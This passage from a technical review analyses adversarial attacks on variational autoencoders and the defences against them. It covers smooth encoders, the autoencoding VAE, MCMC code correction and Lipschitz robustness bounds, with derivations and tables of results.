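The factor of 10⁷ is weak evidence for a different reason. An attacker who leaves x unchanged already has a loss of KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z|y)), the divergence between the codes of two unaltered images, and no sensible search ends with a higher loss. Such a large final loss therefore means that the divergence between the codes of ordinary images was at least as large before any attack. Noisier, more overlapping codes would have a smaller divergence. A few components with very little noise could produce the increase, because the KL divergence divides by the target's variance. Reducing a component's standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.0001 multiplies its contribution by nine million.

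Very uneven variances would also make the KL objective hard to minimise, since it would be extremely steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Sampling may have added to the difficulty, because each layer's distribution depends on a code drawn from the layer below. L-BFGS-B, the optimiser in these attacks, is designed for objectives where the same input always gives the same loss, so it could have stopped early if the attack drew new codes at each step.

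The other attacks support Willetts and colleagues' interpretation. The Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians of this kind, when squared, is

‖μₐ − μ_y‖² + ‖σₐ − σ_y‖²

where a stands for the attacked image. It doesn't divide by the variance, and the Seatbelt-VAE resisted this attack too. The classification results don't depend on the scale of the KL divergence either. So the model probably did gain some robustness, but the size of the gain is unknown. All the attacks were targeted, and none had a fixed budget. An attack better suited to the model could start at δ = y − x, where success is certain, and shrink the perturbation for as long as the code stays close to the target's.

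Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on Seatbelt-VAE since. The closest evidence comes from Ramanaik and colleagues, who attacked related models trained on CelebA. Their method, GRILL, maximises

(change in the output) × (sum of the changes in all intermediate layers)

Gradients from earlier layers can then still move δ when the output's gradient fades. This attack did about as much damage as the best existing one on a β-VAE, up to 13% more on a total-correlation VAE, and 38% to 57% more on NVAE, a hierarchical model without the Seatbelt penalty. The ordinary attacks therefore fell well short only on the hierarchical model. NVAE is much deeper than a Seatbelt-VAE, so the same may not be true of a Seatbelt-VAE, but the result is a good reason to repeat the 2019 tests with a stronger attack.

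### Attacks on the code itself

An attacker may also be able to change the code without touching the image. If a sender encodes pictures and a receiver decodes them, someone who can interfere with the channel between them can add a shift s to the code z. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, look for the most harmful shift of limited size:

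maximise over ‖s‖ ≤ ρ: ‖D(z + s) − D(z)‖²

This search doesn't use the encoder, so the result depends only on the decoder and the starting code. Lu and Chen ran PGD on codes from small VAEs trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, and the reconstructions got worse on all three datasets as ρ grew. In a targeted version on MNIST, a limit of ρ = 1 was enough to turn digits almost completely black.

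They also trained β-TCVAEs on MNIST with β from 1 to 50. They scored robustness as the area between a fixed line and the curve of picture quality against ρ (larger is better). From β = 1 to β = 50, the score fell by 14% when they measured quality with LPIPS and by 12% with the structural similarity index (SSIM). The penalty therefore made codes slightly easier to attack, although Willetts and colleagues had found that it made images harder to attack.

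Lu and Chen also compared VAEs with deterministic versions, whose encoders return a code without noise. The deterministic models were somewhat more robust on MNIST, with an LPIPS area of 0.049 against 0.043 in one comparison. This is surprising, because training with noise should make a decoder more tolerant of shifts. On CelebA, however, the areas were nearly equal, at 0.0376 and 0.0375. The attack was also crude, because by default PGD took ten steps of size 1, as large as the highest limit on MNIST. It therefore mostly jumped between extreme values and could easily have missed more damaging shifts.

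Adversarial training on codes helped a little. After each ordinary update, Lu and Chen computed harmful shifts of up to 0.05 and trained the decoder to return the original image despite them. Measured by SSIM, the resulting model was more robust than the ordinary one to small shifts but less robust to large ones. The extra step doesn't change the encoder, so an altered image can still move the code much further than the decoder has learned to tolerate.

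### Widening the variance in image generators

A diffusion model also hands its decoder slightly wrong codes, because small errors build up during sampling. Li and colleagues wanted autoencoders that tolerate these errors. In March 2026 they proposed replacing the KL term with a variance expansion loss. For one component of the code, the training loss becomes

L = L_rec + a/(σ² + c) + b·exp(|z| − τ)

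L_rec is the usual reconstruction loss, c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and a and b are weights. The term weighted by a becomes very large as σ approaches zero. By itself, it would encourage the encoder to spread its codes further apart so that the same noise mattered less. The exponential term discourages this by penalising large codes.

As before, the noise adds σ²·T to the reconstruction error, where T is the decoder's sensitivity. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero and ignoring c gives

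σ = (a/T)^(1/4)

The encoder therefore adds more noise where the decoder is less sensitive. Li and colleagues contrast this with the KL term, which they describe as a uniform constraint that ignores local differences. But the noise under a KL term also depends on T, as the formula σ² = β/(β + 2T) shows, and it falls faster:

| Decoder sensitivity T | σ with a KL weight of 1 | σ with variance expansion, a = 0.1 |
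|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.0071 | 0.056 |

The new loss mainly preserves more noise where the decoder is sensitive, and it doesn't pull all the means towards zero.

In the same test as the sweep over β, the new loss gave an average variance of 0.06, a PSNR of 26.31 and an FID of 18.90 for generated pictures. The KL model with β = 1 had nearly the same variance, 0.07, but an FID of 23.18, no better than with β = 10⁻⁶. Extra variance alone evidently doesn't explain the improvement. It may depend on which components get the noise, or on the greater freedom of the means. The improvement also holds in other settings. With an autoencoder trained to match the features of a pretrained vision network, and a longer-trained diffusion model, FID fell from 15.82 to 12.89.

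Li and colleagues measured the quality of reconstructions and generated pictures but ran no attacks. Sampling errors arise after the encoder and are not chosen to do harm, whereas an attacker picks the perturbation that moves the code in the most damaging way. In the earlier linear example, the worst perturbation moved the code about 19 times as far as a random one of the same size. The variance expansion loss does not limit that movement, though a decoder trained with more noise may tolerate more of it.

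Comparing pictures is a better test of this than comparing KL-based scores, because extra noise alone lowers those scores. A shift of 1 in one component's mean gives a KL divergence of 50 million when the variance is 10⁻⁸, but about 8 when the variance is 0.06.

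## Tying nearby inputs to nearby codes, in training and at inference

The β-TCVAE and the Seatbelt-VAE change how codes spread out over the whole dataset, but their training objectives don't compare the codes of similar-looking images. A more direct defence is to find a second image close to each training image and penalise the encoder when the two codes differ. The second image can come from an attack, a random transformation, added noise or the decoder. Another option is to leave the encoder unchanged and correct each code after encoding.

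### Smooth encoders

Cemgil and colleagues blamed the fragility of VAE codes on the ELBO, which ignores inputs outside the training set. Their smooth encoder adds such inputs during training. Each update works as follows:

1. Take a training image x and run PGD for a fixed number of steps to find the δ within the budget that moves the code distribution furthest, measured by the Wasserstein distance.
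2. Encode both x and x + δ.
3. Draw a code for x, decode it and compare the result with x.
4. Adjust the weights to improve this reconstruction and to bring the two code distributions closer together.

With z for a code of x and z′ for a code of x + δ, training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] + E[log p(z)] + E[log p(z′)] − (κ/2)·E‖z − z′‖² + H(z, z′)

The coupling strength κ sets how strongly the objective ties the two codes together. H is the entropy of the pair, which is larger when the codes are more spread out and less dependent on each other. The decoder appears only in the first term, as in the ELBO, so it never has to reconstruct x + δ. Adding perturbed images to the training set instead would train the model to generate them too.

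The encoder determines how the codes z and z′ are each distributed, but not how they vary together. The objective uses the joint distribution that maximises it, and the resulting penalty is an entropy-regularised Wasserstein distance. For Gaussian codes with independent components, this joint distribution has a closed form and takes almost no time to compute. The means contribute (κ/2)‖μ(x) − μ(x + δ)‖² to the penalty. The encoder can't lower this term by making the codes noisier, as it could with a KL divergence.

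The coupling has to be fairly strong. At κ = 0, the objective is the ELBO for x minus the KL divergence between the code distribution of x + δ and the prior, so the best code for the perturbed image would be the prior itself, with a mean of zero. For larger κ, an encoder that could choose μ(x + δ) freely would set it to κ/(1 + κ) times μ(x), which is half of μ(x) at κ = 1 and 98% of it at κ = 50. Cemgil and colleagues tried values of κ from 0.01 to 50. They also show that a β-VAE is a special case, in which the extra images are β − 1 unaltered copies of x and nothing couples their codes.

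### What the smooth encoder resists

Cemgil and colleagues used PGD with 100 steps and 10 restarts to attack linear classifiers that take the smooth encoder's mean codes as input. Weaker attacks typically left accuracy much higher. The training attack was weaker, with at most 50 steps and no restarts, because stronger attacks took too long.

On CelebA, with a budget of 0.1 in both training and testing, accuracy under attack rose from zero with the ordinary VAE to an average of 43% over the 17 attributes, and clean accuracy hardly changed. But the two attributes with the best results, baldness and moustaches, are rare. Only about 2% of CelebA faces are labelled bald, so a classifier that always predicts "not bald" is right about 98% of the time, and no attack can change its prediction. Accuracy stayed at about 1% on only three attributes, smiling, gender and lipstick, each of which divides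 the dataset nearly in half. The smooth encoder did help, since the ordinary VAE's classifiers had the same imbalance and still fell to zero, but the 43% average overstates its robustness.

When attacks on the smooth encoder succeeded, the perturbations were easier to interpret. One attack meant to make the classifier detect a moustache added a visible beard to the face, and the reconstruction showed a person with a beard and moustache. Such a perturbation arguably changes the content of the picture, so a different code may be appropriate.

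On MNIST, the ordinary VAE was fragile with both fully connected and convolutional networks. The smooth encoder was more robust with both, especially with convolutional ones.

### Random transformations

Computing an attack for every training image is expensive. Sinha and Dieng (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Variational Auto-Encoders*, use random changes that leave the content of an image intact, such as small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. For an image x and a transformed copy x̃, they maximise

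ELBO(x) + ELBO(x̃) − λ·KL(q(z|x̃) ‖ q(z|x))

averaged over random transformations, where λ is the weight of the consistency penalty. Each update draws one transformation per image, encodes both versions and computes the KL divergence from the formula for Gaussians.

The consistency penalty produced more useful codes, as intended. A linear classifier using the codes of CIFAR-10 images reached 32.6% accuracy with an ordinary VAE, 40.1% when the training set also included transformed images, and 44.7% with the consistency penalty. On MNIST, training on transformed images without the penalty still left an image and its transformed copy in different parts of the code space.

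Sinha and Dieng ran no attacks, and there is little reason to expect their model to resist one. When the transformations change an image by a small δ, the penalty on the means is roughly the average of ‖Jδ‖²/(2σ²) over the transformations, where J is the encoder's Jacobian. It does not directly penalize the encoder's sensitivity in directions in which the transformations never change the image. Slight rotations, rescalings, horizontal shifts and vertical shifts move an MNIST image along only four directions in a 784-dimensional space. Because the encoder uses the same weights for all images, the penalty may have some effect in other directions, but an attacker can search for a direction where it has none.

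The penalty also conflicts with the reconstruction terms. The decoder has to reproduce the image's rotation, so the code must contain the angle, and the two codes can't be identical. A smooth encoder avoids this conflict because its decoder never has to reproduce the perturbation.

### Noisy copies

Random noise has a component in every input direction. If each pixel gets independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average squared movement of the code is, to first order, 0.05² times the sum of the squared singular values of J. Reducing this movement therefore also limits the largest singular value, though less directly than reducing the movement caused by an attack would.

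Irobe, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data*, first tried adding such noisy copies to an ordinary VAE's training set. This did not noticeably improve robustness on MNIST, and the average squared distance between the codes of an image and its noisy copy rose from 0.89 to 3.24.

RAVEN, a method from Irobe and colleagues, ties the two codes together through the prior. The prior draws one shared code from a standard normal distribution and adds a little independent noise to it twice, giving one code for the image and one for its noisy copy. The model reconstructs both images, and a KL term compares their codes with this paired prior. The penalty on the codes' means is the squared gap between them divided by four times the variance of the prior's noise. On MNIST, Irobe and colleagues set the standard deviation of this noise to 0.01, which multiplies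 the squared gap by 2,500. The average squared distance between the codes fell to 0.53.

This prior also makes the codes much less noisy. RAVEN's encoder adds noise to the two codes independently, so σ must be small for them to be as close as the prior requires. Without the reconstruction terms, the best σ would be √2 times the prior's noise, or about 0.014 on MNIST. In a smooth encoder, the pairing lets the two codes share their noise, and the corresponding σ stays at or above 0.71 however strong the coupling is. Low noise may explain why RAVEN reconstructed clean images better, with a squared error on MNIST of 796, compared with 862 for an ordinary VAE and 876 for a smooth encoder.

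Irobe and colleagues report that RAVEN was more accurate under attack than the smooth encoder on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with the largest advantage under strong attacks on Fashion-MNIST. However, their attacks did not use the classifier and only tried to move the code as far as possible, whereas Cemgil and colleagues attacked the classifier's decision directly. A shorter movement in the right direction may be enough to change the label, so RAVEN might not keep its advantage under a direct attack. All the networks were small and fully connected.

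### The autoencoding VAE

In a second 2020 paper, *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, the team behind the smooth encoder took the extra images from the decoder. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues repeatedly encoded and decoded a ColorMNIST image, an MNIST digit with added colour, and found that it gradually changed. The encoder of an ordinary VAE evidently doesn't map the decoder's images back to the codes that produced them.

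The autoencoding VAE (AVAE) trains the encoder to do so:

1. Encode a training image x and draw a code z.
2. Decode z into a new image x̃, and treat x̃ as fixed so that this extra requirement doesn't train the decoder.
3. Encode x̃ and compare its code distribution with a narrow Gaussian around z.

The objective amounts to

ELBO(x) − KL(q(z′|x̃) ‖ N(ρz, (1 − ρ²)I))

averaged over z and x̃, where ρ is between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0 the target is the prior, and as ρ approaches 1 it narrows to a spike at z. Most of the reported results use ρ = 0.975, which gives a target with a standard deviation of 0.22. If one component's mean misses the centre of this target by 0.5, the penalty rises by about 2.5.

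Training does not compute any attacks. Cemgil and colleagues argue that if the decoder describes the data well, the exact posterior (the true distribution of codes given an image under that decoder) tends to be robust, so an encoder that behaves more like this posterior should be robust too. They offer no formal guarantee.

This argument can fail, as the earlier linear VAE shows. Its encoder already matches the posterior, and decoding a code and then encoding the result recovers 99% of the code. The new requirement would therefore change little, even though the worst perturbation moves the code by 20 standard deviations. The method can remove sensitivity caused by a mismatch between encoder and decoder, but not sensitivity that follows from the decoder itself.

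### Comparing the two on ColorMNIST and CelebA

Cemgil and colleagues tested both methods on ColorMNIST with convolutional networks. They trained one classifier to recognise the digit and another to recognise the colour. The budgets limit the L∞ norm of δ, so a budget of 0.1 allows a change of about 26 of the 255 brightness steps in every pixel value. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Model | Digit, clean | Digit, ε = 0.1 | Digit, ε = 0.2 | Colour, ε = 0.2 | Training time |
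|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 93.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 1.8 | 21.8 | 4 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 99.9 | 4 |
| AVAE | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.8 | 87.7 | 1.5 |
| Both, trained at 0.1 | 97.4 | 93.6 | 24.5 | 60.0 | 4.7 |
| Both, trained at 0.2 | 97.6 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 4.7 |

A smooth encoder trained on perturbations of up to 0.1 was almost useless for recognising digits perturbed by 0.2. The AVAE isn't trained for a particular perturbation size, and its accuracy fell more gradually. But a smooth encoder trained at 0.2 was clearly more robust than the AVAE at 0.2 and slightly better at 0.1. On this dataset, the smooth encoder would be the better choice for someone who knows the largest perturbation to defend against and has enough compute for the training. Combining the two methods helped at 0.1, but at 0.2 the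 combination did worse than the smooth encoder alone.

On CelebA the AVAE did better. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 0.1 for five of the attributes, with the number of PGD steps in training for the smooth encoder:

| Attribute | Smooth encoder, 5 steps | Smooth encoder, 20 steps | AVAE | AVAE and smooth encoder, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 72.0 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 87.0 |
| Moustache | 69.5 | 84.4 | 91.5 | 92.3 |
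| Eyeglasses | 20.3 | 33.0 | 68.9 | 67.5 |
| Smiling | 3.1 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Lipstick | 2.0 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| Training time (VAE = 1) | 3.1 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

The AVAE more than doubled the smooth encoder's accuracy for eyeglasses and took less than a third of the training time of the 20-step version. It helped little with smiling and lipstick, the balanced attributes. Its clean accuracy for smiling was 77.7%, nine points below that of the five-step smooth encoder. Image quality also fell, with the FID on ColorMNIST rising from 12.4 for the ordinary VAE to 15.5 for the AVAE. On CelebA, the combination scored 109.4, while each method alone scored about 98. Cemgil and colleagues suspect the extra constraints on the encoder are responsible.

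Kuzina and colleagues question the picture scores reported by Cemgil and colleagues. Their ordinary VAE on ColorMNIST had a squared error of 261 and an FID of 2.1, compared with 1,369 and 12.4 for Cemgil and colleagues' ordinary VAE. They suspected a mistake and contacted the other team, though the two groups' networks and test procedures may also differ. The discrepancy affects the ordinary VAE too, so it doesn't obviously favour either defence, but it makes comparisons between the two groups' results unreliable.

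### Retraining without the original data

A variant of the AVAE can harden the encoder of a pretrained VAE without the original training data. It freezes the decoder, generates images from random codes, and trains the encoder to treat these images consistently. On ColorMNIST, the method raised digit accuracy from 5.8% to 72.8% at a budget of 0.1, and from zero to 20.8% at 0.2. On CelebA, at a budget of 0.1, its accuracy was 57.1% for eyeglasses, compared with 33.0% for the smooth encoder, but only 0.9% for smiling and for lipstick.

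With the decoder frozen, the quality of generated pictures stays the same, and the ColorMNIST FID was identical to the original VAE's. Reconstructions got slightly worse, with the squared error rising from 1,369 to 1,379.

The variant depends on a decoder that produces realistic images from codes drawn at random from the prior. A KL weight of about 10⁻⁶, as used in autoencoders like the SD-VAE, does little to make the distribution of codes match the prior. Random codes would then probably decode to meaningless images, and training on them would teach the encoder little about photographs. Codes generated by a diffusion model could replace the random ones, but Cemgil and colleagues did not test this.

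### Correcting the code at inference

Kuzina and colleagues consider a defender who cannot retrain the model at all. They suspect that an attack moves the code to a place that the decoder's own posterior considers improbable. If so, the defender can start at the attacked code and move it towards more probable ones. For a perturbed image x + δ, define

U(z) = −log p(x + δ|z) − log p(z)

U is low for codes that are likely under the prior and from which the decoder makes the received image probable. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the code as a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is U. The first position is a code drawn from the encoder's distribution for x + δ. One step of the algorithm then works as follows:

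1. Draw a random momentum w from a standard normal distribution.
2. Change w by −(h/2)∇U(z), move z by h·w, and change w by −(h/2)∇U(z) again at the new position. Repeat this, typically 20 times.
3. Compute U(z) + ½‖w‖² at the start and at the end. If it has fallen, keep the new code. If it has risen by an amount r, keep the new code with probability exp(−r), and otherwise return to the old one.

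The step size is h. The third part corrects the error from taking finite steps, so that after enough steps the codes follow the exact posterior for x + δ. The final code goes to the decoder or to a classifier.

A defender could instead use ordinary optimisation to find the code with the lowest U. Kuzina and colleagues preferred random sampling because a VAE's decoder is trained on random codes and they expected randomness to make the defence harder to attack.

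### Why the corrected code should be near the original

The correction uses only the perturbed image, so the chain moves towards the posterior for x + δ and not the posterior for x. Kuzina and colleagues bound how far its codes can be from those the encoder would have given the clean image. They measure this by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The total variation is at most the sum of three quantities:

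- the total variation between the chain's current distribution and the posterior for x + δ, which goes to zero as the number of steps grows
- √(½·KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x + δ))), which measures how much δ changes the posterior
- √(½·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))), which measures how badly the encoder approximates the posterior on the clean image

A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the divergence between the two posteriors has no first-order term in δ and shrinks faster than δ for very small perturbations. Running the chain longer does not remove the encoder's error on clean images, but a more flexible encoder could reduce it.

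Kuzina and colleagues note that the result about δ holds only for perturbations approaching zero, which can be restrictive. In the linear VAE, the worst perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 produces a KL divergence of 200 between the posteriors, so the second quantity, the square root of half that divergence, is 10. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. The perturbation would have to be a hundred times smaller to bring the second quantity down to 0.1.

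The chain wouldn't help in this example either. The encoder matches the decoder's posterior, so an attacked code is already typical for x + δ and the chain would not tend to move it back. The reconstruction would still be acceptable, but a classifier that uses the code would remain vulnerable to the attack. The chain can only help where the encoder doesn't match the decoder's posterior for the perturbed image.

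Kuzina and colleagues tested this by running 500 attacks on an MNIST model and comparing the codes before and after correction. The corrected codes tended to be more probable under the posterior for the clean image. The shift was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.029).

### Results and cost

The correction was better at repairing pictures than at repairing codes for a classifier. The results below are for ordinary VAEs and an L∞ budget of 0.1. Similarity is the MS-SSIM score between the reconstructions of the clean and perturbed images, and each cell gives the value without and with correction:

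| Dataset and task | Similarity | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit | 0.70 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.76 | 0.08 → 0.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.78 → 0.56 | 0.00 → 0.14 |
| ColorMNIST, digit | 0.36 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.42 | 0.04 → 0.16 |
| ColorMNIST, colour | 0.36 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 0.68 |

The defence did not worsen reconstructions of clean inputs, and on MNIST the squared error even fell from 579 to 478, but clean accuracy in classifying ColorMNIST digits fell by more than half. Kuzina and colleagues' claim that the defence doesn't reduce performance on clean inputs therefore holds for reconstruction but not for classification. The classifiers had learned from the encoder's mean codes, and the chain returns random codes from a somewhat different distribution. Training the classifiers on corrected codes might recover some of the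 lost accuracy.

In the same experiments, a single-layer β-TCVAE scored 0.70 for similarity on MNIST, no better than an ordinary VAE, despite the claim that penalising total correlation makes a VAE robust. A β-VAE scored 0.75, or 0.84 with correction, still below the corrected ordinary VAE. In most of these tests, the correction helped more than changing the training objective did.

The main experiments used 500 steps on MNIST and 1,000 on Fashion-MNIST and ColorMNIST. With 20 moves per step, 500 steps take about 10,000 gradient computations through the decoder for every image. That may be more than necessary, because in a separate test on MNIST and ColorMNIST most of the benefit came within the first 100 steps, and going on to 200 added nothing. The times in seconds per image were:

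| Steps | VAE, MNIST | NVAE, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 6.5 |
| 500 | 0.0505 | 31.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1011 | 63.0 |

The correction also improved an attacked NVAE's reconstructions on CelebA, although the settings allowed very little movement. Each step made a single move with h = 0.0001. Over 1,000 steps, the random momentum shifts a component of the code by only about 0.003, and the gradient would have to be around 20,000 to shift it by 0.1. The chain probably stayed very close to its starting point, so what the bound implies for long chains has little bearing on this result.

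### An attacker who knows about the correction

In most of these tests, the attacker knows the encoder but not the correction. Kuzina and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because the correction uses the decoder, which the attacker may not have. The assumption fails for a public autoencoder, since anyone can download both networks.

The MNIST experiments did include an informed attacker, who chose δ to maximise the squared distance between the corrected codes of x + δ and x, so the chain was part of the objective. The attacks mostly failed. The reconstructions of the clean and perturbed images were about as similar as the two images themselves. With very large budgets, up to the full brightness range, the attacker redrew a 4 as a 0 or a 9. The search could therefore find perturbations that moved the posterior, but they visibly changed the image.

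This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the chain is long and random, which may have kept the attacker from getting useful gradients. Each update of δ used a new random run of the chain, which Kuzina and colleagues acknowledge made δ harder to learn. They don't report averaging the gradient over many runs. An attacker could also ignore the chain and look for a δ that changes the decoder's posterior directly, since a long chain converges to that posterior. Kuzina and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

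### Choosing a method

Someone training a new VAE on data they hold can use any of these methods. The smooth encoder is the natural choice when the largest expected perturbation is known and four to eight times the usual training computation is acceptable. The AVAE needs about half as much computation as the smooth encoder, or less, and its protection isn't tied to one perturbation size. Consistency regularisation is worth using for better codes, but not as a defence against an attacker. None of these methods adds computation at inference.

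Someone who has a trained VAE but not its data can retrain the encoder on the decoder's own images or correct each code at inference. Retraining is done once, whereas correction requires extra computation for every image. At 500 steps per image, correcting a million images a day would take about 365 processors running continuously for NVAE, and fewer than one for the small MNIST model. Correction is more practical for occasional use, such as on images that already look suspicious, and for producing images rather than classifying them.

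Both options without data rely on the decoder, as does training an AVAE from scratch. If the decoder responds erratically to small changes in the code, or implies a posterior that is itself sensitive to δ, making the encoder agree with it gives little protection. Protection is most doubtful with decoders trained with almost no noise, including the SD-VAE's. The SD-VAE's training loss also contains perceptual and discriminator terms, so a defender would have to invent the explicit p(x|z) that the correction needs. A smooth encoder's penalty avoids this problem because it compares only the encoder's outputs. Like the smooth encoder method, the later adversarial fine-tuning of the SD-VAE computes attacks during training.

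## Lipschitz limits and guaranteed robustness

The evidence for the defences described so far comes mostly from attacks that failed, and a better attack might have succeeded. A guarantee is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the output by more than a stated amount, however well the attacker searches. For a VAE, the proof needs a limit on how sharply the encoder and decoder respond to changes in their inputs, and must account for the noise in the codes.

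### A bound from noise and slope

Camuto and colleagues derived a lower bound on the robustness margin R, the size below which every perturbation satisfies (r, m)-robustness. With m = 0.5,

R ≥ σ_min·Φ⁻¹(P)/‖J‖_F + higher-order terms

where σ_min is the smallest entry of the encoder's standard deviation for the image and ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian. P is the probability that sampling alone, without any attack, keeps the reconstruction within r of the reconstruction of the mean code. Φ⁻¹ turns this probability into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for P = 0.5 and 1.28 for P = 0.9.

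If σ_min is 0.1, P is 0.9 and the Jacobian's norm is 0.5, the bound is 0.1 × 1.28/0.5, or about 0.26. More noise raises σ_min but lowers P, because the reconstructions vary more. If doubling the noise cuts P from 0.9 to 0.7, Φ⁻¹(P) falls from 1.28 to 0.52 and the bound falls to about 0.21. With a one-component code and a linear decoder, doubling the noise would cut P to 0.59 and the bound to 0.09.

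The proof assumes the worst decoder consistent with P. A code is good if its reconstruction lies within r, and bad otherwise. Without an attack, the encoder produces a good code with probability P. An attack shifts the encoder's whole distribution. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about optimal statistical tests, the shift does the most harm when a flat boundary at right angles to it separates good codes from bad ones. The worst direction is that of the component with the least noise, where the boundary lies σ_min·Φ⁻¹(P) from the original mean. A shift of that length puts the mean on the boundary, so half the codes are bad and the criterion fails. With any shorter shift, more than half the codes stay good for any decoder consistent with P.

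The last step is to convert the shift in the code into a perturbation of the image. To first order, the mean moves by Jδ, whose length is at most ‖J‖_F·‖δ‖. The largest singular value of J could replace the Frobenius norm here and is never larger. In the earlier linear encoder, the largest singular value is 4 and the Frobenius norm is 6, so this change alone would raise the robustness bound by half.

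A tester has to estimate P by sampling codes, and the number of samples limits the bound. If 1,000 codes all decode to within r, the tester can be 95% confident only that P is above 0.997. This corresponds to 2.75 standard deviations, so the example's bound could not exceed 0.55, even if the true P were much closer to 1. A million samples would raise this limit only to 0.91.

### Why this is not yet a guarantee

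The higher-order terms vanish as the perturbation shrinks to zero, but the theorem doesn't limit them for a perturbation of a given size. Suppose that changing one pixel value by t moves the encoder's mean by 0.5t + 50t³. The Jacobian at the original image is 0.5, as in the example, so the linear estimate for t = 0.26 is a movement of 0.13, but the actual movement is about 1.0. The code reaches the worst-case boundary at t = 0.11, less than half the supposed margin of 0.26.

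Camuto and colleagues point out an exception for networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. Such a network is exactly linear in some region around each image, and the higher-order terms are zero if all perturbations up to the bound stay inside that region. The formula doesn't give the region's extent, so a tester would have to check this separately. The theorem also assumes that the perturbation leaves σ unchanged.

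Without its higher-order terms, the bound rose almost linearly with margins estimated using maximum damage attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, and was fairly close to them. This makes the bound a convenient score for comparing models. The results don't show that it stays below the true margin, because an attack that misses the worst perturbation overestimates that margin.

Estimated margins on MNIST also grew when Camuto and colleagues added a constant to σ during training. They had less success testing the role of the Jacobian. Penalising its norm directly made the VAEs generate worse data, so the models were hard to compare.

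### A margin that holds for every image

Barrett and colleagues replaced the Jacobian at one image with a limit that holds everywhere. A function f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L·‖x₁ − x₂‖

for every pair of inputs, and the smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. The inequality holds at any distance, so there are no higher-order terms to neglect.

Let the decoder D be a-Lipschitz, let the encoder's mean be b-Lipschitz, and let σ be the same for every image. The margin then follows in four steps:

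1. Draw a code z for x and a code z′ for x + δ. Their reconstructions differ by at most a·‖z′ − z‖, so they can differ by more than r only if the codes are more than r/a apart.
2. The means of the two codes are at most b·‖δ‖ apart, and the two independent draws of noise add 2‖σ‖² to the average squared distance. This average is therefore at most b²‖δ‖² + 2‖σ‖².
3. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a level T with a probability of at most its average divided by T. The probability of failure is therefore at most (b²‖δ‖² + 2‖σ‖²)/(r/a)².
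4. Robustness requires this probability to be no more than 1 − m. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the margin.

Barrett and colleagues reach the term 2‖σ‖² in their proof but then loosen it to 4‖σ‖², so their published margin is

R ≥ √((1 − m)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²)/b

For a = b = 2, r = 10 and m = 0.5, the margin is √(12.5 − 4)/2 ≈ 1.46 at ‖σ‖ = 1. At ‖σ‖ = 2 the expression under the root is negative, so this bound gives no guarantee. Keeping the tighter term would give margins of 1.62 at ‖σ‖ = 1 and 1.06 at ‖σ‖ = 2. A model without noise would have a margin of r/(ab) = 2.5, since its reconstruction can't move by more than ab·‖δ‖.

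Markov's inequality uses only the average and ignores the shape of the distribution. Barrett and colleagues therefore offer another bound, which uses the fact that the squared length of Gaussian noise follows a chi-squared distribution. To keep the formula simple, they treat every component as if it had the noise of the whole code. If a code has ten equally noisy components, the exact distribution gives a better margin:

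| ‖σ‖ | Markov, as published | Markov with 2‖σ‖² | Chi-squared, as published | Chi-squared, equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 1.77 | 2.16 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.62 | none | 1.82 |
| 2 | none | 1.06 | none | 1.13 |

"None" means only that the bound proves nothing. The same model can have a positive margin by a better proof.

### When the noise depends on the image

Most encoders choose σ for each image, so an attacker can increase the noise as well as move the mean. Suppose σ(x) is c-Lipschitz, and write s for ‖σ(x)‖ and t for ‖δ‖. The noise for the perturbed image then has a norm of at most s + ct, and the average squared distance between the codes is at most

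b²t² + (s + ct)² + s²

Setting this equal to K = (1 − m)(r/a)² gives a quadratic equation in t. Its positive solution is the margin:

R ≥ [√(c²s² + (b² + c²)(K − 2s²)) − cs]/(b² + c²)

This requires K > 2s². With s = 1 and c = 1, as before, the margin is 1.26, compared with 1.62 when the noise is fixed.

Barrett and colleagues use a looser limit on the noise, which reduces the margin to 0.96. Their printed formula also has 4s where their proof has 4s². The two agree at s = 1, and for smaller s the printed formula gives a smaller margin than the proof allows. For s above 2, it can give a larger margin than is guaranteed. At s = 3, it gives a margin of 0.04 in this example, while even the tighter derivation above gives none.

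This margin applies to a single image, because s differs between images. A margin for all images needs an upper limit on s. Barrett and colleagues' encoder produces σ with a sigmoid, which keeps each entry below 1, but the norm of ten such entries can be as large as 3.2. With r = 8, m = 0.5 and a = 5, the bound above requires s below 0.8. Fixing σ avoids the problem. According to Barrett and colleagues, a VAE can train with a fixed σ without serious loss, and a developer can also set σ after training, since the bound depends only on the σ used when the model runs.

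### Building networks that obey the limit

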